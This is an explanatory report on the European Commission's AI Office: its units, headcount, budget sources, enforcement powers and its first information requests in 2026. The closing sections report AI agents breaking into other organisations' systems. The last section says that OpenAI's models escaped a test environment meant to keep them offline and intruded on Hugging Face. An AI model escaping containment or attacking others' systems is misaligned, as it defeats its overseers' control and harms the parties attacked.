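# Staffing and budget of the European Commission's AI Office

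## The AI Office, its units and its headcount since 2024

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and implements the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act at European level. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. National authorities supervise much of it, while the AI Office directly enforces the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Those rules have applied to the companies that provide such models since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish breaches. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to open investigations, order corrective measures and impose fines. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) described this change on the eve of that date. In early 2024, before the office opened, member states were already asking whether it would have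 enough staff.

A GPAI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?* adds that the developer may not know about some of these uses, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because their models carry "systemic risk", the possibility of large-scale harm. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, gives the Commission's list of such risks, which has five broad types: cyberattacks, manipulation that harms people, damage to fundamental rights, humans losing control of an AI, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

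### Legal status and categories of staff

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024 as a directorate within its digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), rather than as a separate agency. The department's management plan covers the office, as Kroet reported in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, and the Commission hires its staff under the ordinary EU employment categories. Lucilla Sioli, who previously ran the Commission's directorate for AI and digital industry, has led the office from the start. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* still named her as director in May 2026.

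Some staff are permanent officials, and others are contract agents, whom the Commission employs outside the permanent civil-service posts. According to the European Commission's *Administrative Assistant* (2026) vacancy notice, contract agents generally get fixed-term contracts, with a maximum of six years in any EU institution. The limit also applies to some enforcement work, since the Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026) notice advertised a contract-agent post for a lawyer in the unit that handles investigations. Someone who joins on a six-year contract in 2026 has to leave or win another kind of post by 2032.

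In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) invited applications for about 40 more contract-agent jobs in 2027, all in AI Act enforcement. It sought technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, and reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.

Seconded national experts, whom national administrations or similar bodies lend to the Commission, make up another part of the staff. In mid-2024 the European Commission (2024) asked member states for 20 of them: six technology specialists, seven legal officers and seven policy specialists. A secondment was to last one year, with a possible extension of up to four years. Twenty experts would have been a seventh of the 140 staff the Commission had announced for the whole office a few weeks earlier.

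### The six units

The office has six units and two advisers, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. Two of the units enforce the AI Act.

The Regulation and Compliance unit, which DG CONNECT labels A.2, does the legal work. It contributes to investigations and handles sanctions, according to the summary of the Commission's launch announcement in Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The AI Safety unit, A.3, does the technical work, which Eunews (2024) described as identifying the systemic risks of very capable models, possible ways to reduce them, and approaches to evaluation and testing. A serious case against a model provider would probably need both units, since A.2's lawyers would depend on A.3 to establish what a model can do.

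The other four units promote AI research and adoption:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics supports and funds research and development. It also coordinates GenAI4EU, an initiative to get generative models into European industry and the public sector.
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination oversees the EU's AI strategy, follows trends and investment, and encourages uptake through innovation hubs, the computing centres called AI Factories, and regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for trying out new systems).
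- AI for Societal Good runs international projects in fields such as weather modelling, cancer diagnosis and digital twins for reconstruction.
- AI in Health and Life Sciences covers those two sectors.

The descriptions of the first three come from the Commission's launch text, which EUbusiness republished. The health unit did not exist at launch but had been added by mid-2025, when data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* listed all six units.

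The two advisers do not belong to any unit. One covers international affairs, and the other, the lead scientific adviser, is responsible for the office's scientific approach to GPAI models. Any headcount for the AI Office includes many people who have no part in supervising model providers, because the directorate handles research funding and industrial policy as well as enforcement.

### Headcount, planned and actual

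Kroet, citing the minutes of a meeting between the Commission and national diplomats, reported that the Commission first planned for about 100 people, with 80 attracted from elsewhere and 20 transferred from within. By 29 May 2024, when the Commission presented the office's structure, the number had risen to "more than 140". Some of the increase may be existing staff rather than additional recruits, because the new office took over work on robotics, research and AI policy, and the people already doing that work would have counted towards the total.

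The figure of 140 staff was a target, but some accounts of the launch presented it as the actual headcount. The Law Society Gazette wrote that the office "will employ more than 140 staff", and KAN's *European AI Office* refers to a "planned staff of 140". EUbusiness, however, described the office as already "employing" that many. Thierry Breton, then the internal market commissioner, praised "its 140 talented women and men" in a statement reproduced in BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) added to the confusion in June by reporting that the office had filled all but two of its positions. It then names the director and the heads of unit, so it can only mean management positions.

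On 12 December 2024 the Commission was still recruiting technology specialists and administrative assistants for the AI Office from its March calls, and had only just opened calls for legal and policy officers (European Commission, *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds*, 2024). Eight days later, in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, put the staff at around 85, with around 30 of them assigned to implementing the Act. Voss was arguing for a much larger office and had a reason to choose a low figure, but 85 fits well with the figure reported five months later. In May 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) gave the total as 100 full-time positions, with 140 planned by the end of that year.

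By September 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In about June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the Polish MEP Piotr Müller in a written answer that the office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández quotes the answer in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At the end of July a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff.

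| Date | Planned | In post | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 February 2024 | About 100 (80 recruited, 20 transferred) | | Kroet |
| 29 May 2024 | More than 140 | | Law Society Gazette |
| 20 December 2024 | | About 85 (an MEP's figure) | Voss |
| 16 May 2025 | 140 by the end of 2025 | 100 | Kroet |
| Mid-2025 | | More than 100 | data.europa.eu |
| September 2025 | 35 more by the end of 2025 | More than 125 | Transformer |
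| About June 2026 | | More than 140 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 30 July 2026 | | 145 | Soares |

The office reached its launch target about two years after the Commission announced it. It also fell behind its later plans. It had 125 staff in September 2025, and recruiting 35 more by that December would have brought the total to about 160, but seven months after the deadline it had 145. Departures may explain some of the gap, since some recruits would have replaced people who left. Transformer found at least two staff who left for the UK's AI Security Institute during 2025.

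Hiring also appears to have slowed. In the nine months between Voss's count and September 2025, the office grew by roughly 40 people, or four to five a month. Over the following ten months it added at most 20, or about two a month. These rates are rough, because "more than 125" could mean several more and Voss gave a round number, but rounding probably can't account for the difference.

The 145 of July 2026 is the latest total for the whole office. A later figure, from September, covers only the AI Safety unit.

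### How many people work on enforcement

The Commission official who gave Soares the total also gave headcounts for the two enforcement units: 38 people in AI Safety and 34 in Regulation and Compliance. Together, the two units have 72 people, about half of the 145. The remaining 73 work on research, adoption and the office's other business.

Most of the staff added since 2024 seem to work on enforcement. If the 30 people Voss counted as working on the AI Act were the staff of these two units, which he implies but does not state, the units gained about 42 of the roughly 60 people who joined in those 19 months. Voss also recalled a December 2023 promise of 80 additional staff to implement the Act. In July 2026 the two units had 72 people in total, including those who had worked on AI regulation before the office existed.

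Other counts of the AI Safety unit range from 36 to "over 40". Virkkunen's answer of about June 2026 gave "over 40". *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 on 28 July, and the official gave 38 two days later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times article of 27 September that put the unit at about 40. A few arrivals and departures could explain the whole range, and so could different treatment of seconded experts, trainees or posts with a recruit on the way. "About 40" is compatible with any of these figures, but rounding cannot explain the difference between "over 40" in June and 38 in July. Either some people left in between or the two statements count different groups, and the Commission has not said which.

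The low counts caused more trouble when people applied them to enforcement as a whole. Stan's figure of 36 covers only the unit that evaluates models, but the headline used it as the size of the entire enforcement team, which also includes lawyers. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, an organisation that had called for active use of the new powers, told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement". She can't have meant both units, which together have twice as many people. She may have meant the Regulation and Compliance unit, whose 34 people handle investigations and sanctions, or she may have been repeating a version of the AI Safety count. The first reading fits her wording better, and would make her number right for the legal side, but it excludes the specialists whose evaluations a case would rest on.

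The 72 is better read as a rough ceiling on the number of people who supervise GPAI providers, and the 35 is not an exact count either. The Regulation and Compliance unit also has to help member states apply the Act consistently, and both units include support staff. In August 2025, for instance, the European Commission's *Administrative Agent* (2025) notice advertised a secretarial and administrative post in AI Safety.

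The number 38 can also cause confusion because it is both the size of the AI Safety unit and, by coincidence, the number of extra posts the Commission has proposed for the office, subject to the 2027 budget. According to McNeil, the EU "is now expanding" the office with those 38 people.

### Two leadership posts

When the units started work in June 2024, the AI Safety unit had no appointed head and the office had no lead scientific adviser, and both posts stayed empty for much of this period. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, would run the unit, but he did not get the job. Four days after that report, Agence Europe still listed both posts as vacant and expected no announcement before the summer.

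The unit hired its first specialists while it had no head. Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and RAND, was the first, and others came from Google and the UK institute. On 19 December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the Commission had chosen Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, to lead it. The post had been vacant for eighteen months. In that time, the office had overseen the drafting of the Code of Practice, which GPAI providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act, and the GPAI rules had begun to apply.

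Finding the adviser took longer. The Commission first looked among its own officials, which Petropoulos and Reddel criticised in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They doubted that an internal candidate would have the scientific credentials. The adviser would also influence hiring, and they expected a weak appointment to put off other technical recruits. The Commission then advertised the post in November and December 2024. According to the advertisement, the adviser would lead the scientific approach to GPAI across the office and concentrate on testing and evaluating models, together with the AI Safety unit. By May 2025 the Commission had received dozens of applications but appointed nobody.

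The Code of Practice missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 in the same period. An official told Kroet that it was late because participants had asked for more time to comment.

Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control at Oxford, eventually became lead scientific adviser. The University of Oxford's undated announcement, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, places the appointment when the EU "begins enforcing key provisions" of the Act. This suggests that he was appointed in the summer of 2026, after the post had been vacant for about two years. Bertuzzi found the post still empty in December 2025, so the vacancy cannot have been much shorter than eighteen months.

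### What the staff figures count

Nearly all of these totals come from officials' statements to journalists, a parliamentary answer or promotional pages. They are reliable enough to show that the office grew from about 85 people at the end of 2024 to about 145 in mid-2026. They are much less reliable for differences of five or ten, partly because of the phrase "more than". For example, the Commission's own page on the office mentions a political agreement of 7 May 2026, so it was revised after that date, but it still gives the staff as "more than 125". Virkkunen said "more than 140" about a month later. Both statements can be true, but a reader who relied on the Commission's page would have underestimated the staff by about 20 people.

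The published totals also combine permanent officials, contract agents with a six-year limit and national experts on one-year loans, so they do not show how much of the present team the Commission can expect to keep. Nor do they distinguish evaluators of AI models from administrative assistants. Virkkunen gave slightly more detail than most in her answer, saying that a majority of the AI Safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but she did not say how many.

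The office has access to experts who are not among its 145 staff but may well matter in a difficult case. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports DG CONNECT, which has its own cybersecurity unit, and a scientific panel of independent experts advises on GPAI models.

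## What the budget documents show

The AI Office has no budget of its own. The Commission spread the office's costs over several parts of the EU budget that also pay for other work, so a single figure for "the AI Office's budget" is likely to leave something out or mix different kinds of funding.

The Commission seems to have considered a simpler arrangement, in which the office would have a separate budget line. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* describes a draft with such a line, obtained by the news site Euractiv. The decision that the Commission adopted on 24 January 2024 does not include it.

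### Where the money comes from

Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) treats each type of cost differently:

- Officials come from DG CONNECT's existing staff. They either worked on AI already or moved from elsewhere in the department, and the Commission pays them from the administrative heading of the EU budget.
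- Contract agents and other external staff get their pay from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's spending programme for digital technology. The Commission uses the part of the programme set aside for administrative support.
- Operational spending comes from the part of Digital Europe that funds AI. Outside contracts, such as those for evaluating models, would belong here.

These budget lines cover much more than the office. The AI part of Digital Europe, for example, also pays for projects that help companies and public bodies use AI. Adding up the lines would greatly overstate what the office has to spend, while counting only one would leave out some of its staff or all of its contracts.

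### The 2024 reshuffle

The Commission began adjusting its Digital Europe programme before it founded the AI Office. On 14 December 2023, six days after negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act, it changed the programme's plans for 2024. Agence Europe's *‘Digital Europe’, European Commission earmarks a budget of €762.7 million* (2023) reported that nearly €549 million of that total would go to projects using digital technologies. It also reported that other "actions" would support the implementation of AI legislation, but gave no amount for that support.

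At a meeting a few weeks later, several member states, including Denmark, Finland and Sweden, asked the Commission how it would redistribute the money, according to the minutes that Kroet saw. The programme was meant for projects in fields such as cybersecurity and supercomputing, so funding the office could leave less for them. The Commission replied that it was not counting on additional financing within the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027. The office would therefore have to rely on money taken from other uses until the end of 2027.

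### The €46.5 million figure

The most commonly cited figure for the office's budget is €46.5 million. Transformer used it in September 2025 and credited the Center for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. It comes from CFG's brief *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. The brief dates from about September 2024, since it describes the office's May launch as just over 104 days earlier.

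CFG calls the €46.5 million "setup funding" in a table and the office's "initial budget" in the text, and says it was "reallocated from existing budgets". That matches Article 8 and the Commission's answer to the member states. But the brief does not specify which years the money covers, how much of it is for staff, or which Commission document the figure comes from. CFG based its research on public documents and interviews with people at the institutes, so the figure could have come from either. CFG also describes the scale of later funding as unknown.

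The €46.5 million is therefore best treated as an estimate of start-up money, not an annual budget, and nothing in the brief supports using it for 2025 or 2026. Transformer's article does not independently confirm the figure, because it relies on CFG.

### What Digital Europe sets aside for the office

For later years, the clearest evidence of money reserved for the office is a footnote in the cost estimate for the Digital Omnibus on AI. This amendment to the AI Act, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave the office more supervisory tasks. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), assigns €500,000 to those tasks in each of 2026 and 2027 from the AI part of the Digital Europe programme. According to the footnote, the programme's plan for those years had already earmarked this money for the AI Office.

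It's unclear whether the €500,000 is the whole earmark or only the share the Commission intended to spend on the new tasks. The second seems more likely, since the office also has to pay for outside technical work on general-purpose AI models, and half a million euros would not buy much. The costing does not break down the money by contract or include an amount for model evaluation.

The earmarks can also change during the programme, so a figure from one version of the plan may not hold in the next. The Commission amended the 2025–2027 plan "to keep pace with Europe's evolving digital priorities" (European Commission, *Digital Europe Programme amended to support the deployment of innovative digital capacities*).

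### The staff requested in the Digital Omnibus

The Commission attaches a "legislative financial statement", which estimates the staff and money needed, to proposals that affect the EU budget. The statement for the Digital Omnibus, published in November 2025, is unusually useful because it covers only the AI Office and gives staff numbers and costs. It counts staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one person working full-time for a year.

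The Commission estimated that the new tasks would take 53 full-time equivalents. It planned to cover 15 with existing office staff and 38 with additional staff. Two weeks before the proposal came out, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the office planned to hire "another 53 people", but the published statement shows that the 53 included the 15 existing staff.

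The 15 staff consist of five officials, about five contract agents with legal and procedural expertise, three contract agents to set up and run an EU-level regulatory sandbox by 2028, and two people to manage IT tools. All 38 additional staff would be external, so the plan included no new permanent posts.

The Commission justified its request for 38 posts entirely by the new tasks, which concern AI systems (products built with AI) rather than the GPAI models underneath them. It told the Parliament and the Council that current staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision", meaning that the office had enough people for its existing GPAI duties. This was nine months before its power to enforce those duties began. The request is therefore not evidence that the Commission thought GPAI supervision was understaffed, and the posts were not meant to strengthen it directly.

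There could be some indirect benefit. The Commission expected evaluations of models and of systems from the same provider to inform each other, and a lawyer hired for one kind of case can presumably help with another. But the Commission described the office's staff as "fully allocated" to implementing the AI Act, so redeploying 15 of them, about a tenth of the 145 people the office had in July 2026, would leave fewer people for existing tasks. The statement does not identify the units they would leave, although the five with legal expertise could well come from Regulation and Compliance, which had only 34 people.

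### How the Commission costed the new tasks

The Commission put the total cost at €4.107 million in 2026 and €7.748 million in 2027. These are commitments, meaning the amounts the EU can pledge in a given year, and actual payments may follow later. The totals consist of the following, in millions of euros:

| Item | Source of money | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 external staff | Digital Europe, administrative support | 2.429 | 4.858 |
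| Other administrative costs | Digital Europe, administrative support | 0.213 | 1.425 |
| Operational spending | Digital Europe, AI | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 officials | Administrative heading | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Other administrative costs | Administrative heading | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 4.107 | 7.748 |

The cost of external staff doubles in 2027 because the Commission assumed they would work for only six months of 2026. The budget includes no separate spending on IT in either year, even though the office planned to extend its tools for handling cases and registering AI systems.

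The costing covers 48 external staff, but only 38 of them are new. The other ten are existing external staff whom the office planned to redeploy. Their pay is included in the cost of the new tasks, but it isn't an extra cost to the EU because the Commission was already paying them. One footnote describes all 48 as "additional FTEs" compared with the staffing agreed for 2026, but it is probably loosely worded, since the staffing table and the explanatory text both give 38.

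The statement provides for the full €7.748 million to be financed "through redeployment", so none of it is new money for the EU budget. For 2026, the Commission planned to cover the Digital Europe staff costs from the programme's existing administrative allowance. For 2027, it planned to take the money from the AI part of the programme, which would mean using funds for AI projects to pay supervisors. The Commission argued that this was a proper use of the programme because the amendment would help accelerate AI development and deployment in Europe.

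At the average rate in the costing, the 38 new people would cost about €3.8 million in 2027, so only about half of the €7.748 million total would pay for extra capacity. Much of the rest is pay for the 15 people the office already had.

### What one more person costs

Under the costing, 48 external staff would cost €4.858 million in 2027, or about €101,000 each, and the five officials would cost €0.940 million, or €188,000 each. These per-person costs can be used to estimate the cost of a larger office.

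An outside recommendation, for example, calls for 160 enforcement staff. The two enforcement units had 72 people in July 2026, so they would need another 88. If all of them were contract staff, the calculation would be:

88 × €101,000 ≈ €8.9 million a year

This excludes computing, outside contracts and overheads. The Commission's costing adds €1.425 million in other administrative costs for the 48 external staff in 2027, which gives some idea of the overheads. Adding them at the same rate raises the cost to about €131,000 per person, or €11.5 million for 88 people. If the Commission used officials instead, their pay alone would be about €16.5 million.

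A team of senior technical specialists would probably cost more than the average for contract staff. Transformer found that recent job advertisements for the office offered between $55,000 and $120,000. The top of that range is about €101,000 at Transformer's exchange rate, excluding any employer costs beyond salary.

The same rates give a rough estimate of the whole office's pay bill, which the Commission does not list separately in these documents. For 145 people, it would be about €15 million a year if all were external staff and about €27 million if all were officials. The real figure should be in between, as the office employs both. The €46.5 million that CFG reported would therefore cover roughly 20 to 38 months of pay for the office at its 2026 size. This suggests that the money was probably intended for more than one year, or for contracts and equipment as well as pay.

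### Whether the office got the 38 posts

The 38 posts were still a proposal at the end of July 2026, as Soares reported. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) presented them as an expansion already under way. The financial statement supports Soares's account, because the Commission left its request for 2027 to that year's budget procedure.

The timetable had also slipped. The Commission had costed the external staff for the second half of 2026, but at the start of that period it was still waiting for the 2027 budget. The contract-agent jobs it advertised in July were also for 2027.

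The Commission proposed €199.9 billion in commitments for the whole EU in 2027. On 4 September the Council asked for cuts of €1 billion, according to *The European Union’s budget for 2027* (2026), a summary by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). The Parliament's budget committee voted to reverse all the cuts, and on 9 October the Commission lowered its own proposal by €365.3 million.

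The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the 2027 budget on 11 November, with €199.7 billion in commitments, according to EPRS's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026). The Parliament gave final approval on 25 November by 406 votes to 184, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). The €211.5 billion in that title refers to payments.

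The Commission made the 38 posts conditional on a 2027 budget, and that condition has therefore been met, but the budget may not include money for them. The Parliament's negotiators won €300 million more than the Commission had proposed. The Brussels Times lists research, transport, civil protection and several other areas among the beneficiaries, but not the AI Office. This omission is only weak evidence that the posts were not funded, because the Commission meant to pay for them by moving money within Digital Europe, which would not have to appear among the increases.

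Similar budget lines provide better evidence. The Council of the European Union's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026) compares the amounts at each stage of the negotiations. The Council had wanted to cut one line for the management costs of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, from €89.7 million to €77.4 million. The final deal restored the full amount on that line and on three others for research management. If negotiators treated Digital Europe's administrative support the same way, the Commission would have received what it asked for.

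It seems more likely than not that the office can pay for the 38 posts in 2027. The sum is small, and the Commission had already proposed where to find it and started looking for candidates. This is an inference, and the posts remain unconfirmed. The relevant budget line is 02 01 30 01, Digital Europe's support expenditure, but an increase there would not be conclusive because the line also covers other staff. The 38 are external staff, so they would not appear in the budget's list of permanent and temporary posts. The Commission would still have to assign the money to the AI Office and fill the jobs.

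### Funding after 2027

The 2027 budget is the last under the EU's current seven-year plan. The Commission expected the new tasks to continue indefinitely and estimated their cost after 2027 at €8.248 million, presumably per year. It assigned €7.283 million of this to Digital Europe's administrative support line, so the office will need an equivalent source of funding in the next plan.

The EU had not agreed on that plan by mid-October 2026. Scott (2026) reported in *EU’s Digital Sovereignty Push Runs Up Against Budget Cuts for Civil Society* that the EU wanted to finish by the end of the year, and that the budget would cover enforcing its digital rules as well as farm subsidies, support for Ukraine and much else. National governments were still working out a common position before negotiating with the Parliament and the Commission. An agreement by December would leave 2027 for passing the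 necessary legislation. Contract agents who join the office in 2027 could stay until 2033, and most of their pay would then have to come from a budget that the EU was still negotiating when the Commission invited them to apply.

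## Enforcement duties and the capacity to carry them out

Marcelin (2026) notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the Commission alone enforces the GPAI rules. If the AI Office has too few staff to pursue a model provider, no national regulator can do it instead.

### The four powers and the work they create

The first power, in Article 91 of the Act, is to request information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on models as examples of what the office can demand. Sending a request takes little effort, since the provider has to gather the material. The office's main work is judging whether the answers are complete and whether the safety measures they describe are good enough.

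Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model itself when the information it has is insufficient, or after its Scientific Panel of outside experts issues a formal warning about a systemic risk. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission first adopts a decision specifying the access it needs and a deadline. This access can include source code, the model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it, and can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluators' activity. Using this much access well requires people who could do similar work at an AI company, so the size and skill of the AI Safety unit probably matter more here than for any other power.

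Under Article 93, the office can order a provider to comply with the rules or reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers on systemic risk legally binding. Such a case still takes some staff time afterwards, because someone has to check that the provider keeps its commitments.

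The last power is to impose fines, which Article 101 caps at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies whether a provider breaks the rules, fails to answer an information request, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a required measure. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring requests or refusing access, but those amounts come from Article 99, which concerns AI systems rather than models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives only the higher ceiling.

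Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company facing a fine that large is likely to contest every step, and the procedure gives it several opportunities. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must then give the company's outside lawyers and experts access to the case file, while deciding which documents contain other people's business secrets. The Regulation and Compliance unit would handle most of this work.

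Two rules make the procedure easier for a small office. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It also has five years to impose a fine, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), so it can postpone a case without immediately losing the chance to impose one.

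Some of the work on models has not started yet. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### Tasks added by the Digital Omnibus

The final Digital Omnibus, which the Parliament and the Council adopted on the basis of the European Commission's proposal, makes the AI Office solely responsible for two groups of AI systems:

- Systems built on a GPAI model by the model's own provider or by another company in the same group. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is an example.
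- Systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined by the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

The first group has exceptions. For example, national authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and for some systems used by police, courts and banks.

These tasks are harder to plan for than model supervision, because outsiders can create work for the office. Anyone can complain about a system it supervises. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to act, and the office then has four months to announce whether it will, or explain why not. National authorities must send these requests through an official contact point, and Marcelin found that only eight of the 27 member states had one on the Commission's list in March 2026. The office has therefore probably received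 few requests so far, but the number could rise as more countries join the list.

The office will also receive reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems under its supervision. If such a system needs an outside assessment before release, the office is responsible for the assessment but must delegate it to an accredited testing body, which the provider pays. Most rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. For now, the office's work on AI systems mainly concerns prohibited practices and the new transparency rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Oversight of AI in large platforms starts with the risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires, so the Commission's platform team may do some of the initial work.

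The legislators also added a sentence to the Act entitling the office to "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure, but did not define "adequate". In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, they wrote that the office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise, whereas all 38 additional posts in the Commission's plan were for external staff. The preamble is not binding, but it suggests that the Parliament and the Council wanted a more stable workforce than the Commission had proposed.

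The amendment gives the office one new way to cover its costs. When an AI system breaks the rules, the office can reclaim the full cost of supervision and enforcement, including staff time, from the company responsible. The money comes too late to pay for hiring, since the office has to do the work first.

### What outside experts can take over

The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting in the summer of 2026. It advises the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. The Commission can also appoint panel members directly to evaluate models on its behalf, whereas it must find other experts through an open call or public procurement.

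The panel could therefore make many more people available for a particular evaluation. But for each appointment, the Commission must consider the expert's links with AI companies, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and check their security arrangements. Many people who know how to test the most capable models have probably worked with the companies that make them. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the office's own safety team.

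The office can also hire contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a planned €9.08 million tender, divided into six lots, for contractors to help monitor compliance and assess the risks of GPAI models. At the rates in the Commission's costing, that would pay for about 90 contract staff for a year. This is a large sum for an office of 145 people, and estimates of its technical capacity that count only employees will be too low.

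Neither panel members nor contractors can decide that a provider has broken the law, order it to withdraw a model or fine it. Commission staff also have to define the evaluation, secure access to the model and turn the results into evidence that would survive a challenge in court. Outside help therefore reduces the AI Safety unit's workload more than the lawyers', and could increase the lawyers' workload if it leads to more cases.

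### The record from August to December 2026

The office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

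Not all of these companies faced the same questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a Euractiv report, describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright, including the summaries of training content that the Act requires. The other asked selected developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, says the second group received extra questions about their systemic-risk duties. In both accounts, only the second group was asked about safety practices.

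The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Digital Omnibus, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" about an AI system, but it can be fined for a misleading reply. Model providers that ignored the August requests could still face a fine, because Article 101 separately allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

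In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to incidents that summer in which the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The office had first looked at documents that the companies provided voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests may be the August questions rather than a second round, since the subjects Virkkunen listed (security, external evaluation and monitoring of use) closely match them.

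*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) described the office as "investigating" the two companies, but the office had not opened formal proceedings. On 5 December, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the office was preparing to open them, possibly that month or in January. As of that date, the Commission had announced no formal case or fine against a model provider and no model evaluation, although an evaluation could have been under way privately.

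It's too early to treat the lack of fines as a sign of understaffing. The Commission's early cases under the DSA produced no fines in their first year, even though, as Christoph notes, the team had more staff and years of experience with competition law. Politics may also slow decisions. Soares reported that President Trump had threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law.

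The office has shown that it can contact more than 30 companies soon after gaining a new power. Handling the replies is a harder test, since there is almost one company for each of the 34 people in the Regulation and Compliance unit, and some of those people have other duties. A model evaluation or a contested case would provide much better evidence of the office's capacity, because its own staff would have to do more of the work.

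### The Hugging Face intrusion

The incident behind the expected OpenAI case happened in July 2026, shortly before the office gained its powers. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of its models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to Faisal, the models exploited vulnerabilities to escape, then used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models.

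Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post" and called for the office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese outlet Yicai). If Benifei is right, a year of regular dialogue with providers did not give the office early warning of a major incident.

Until 2 August the office could ask OpenAI for information but could not compel an answer, so extra staff would have made little difference to what it could order in July. After 2 August it could demand documents, seek access to the models and, in an urgent case, order interim measures. It appears to have demanded documents.

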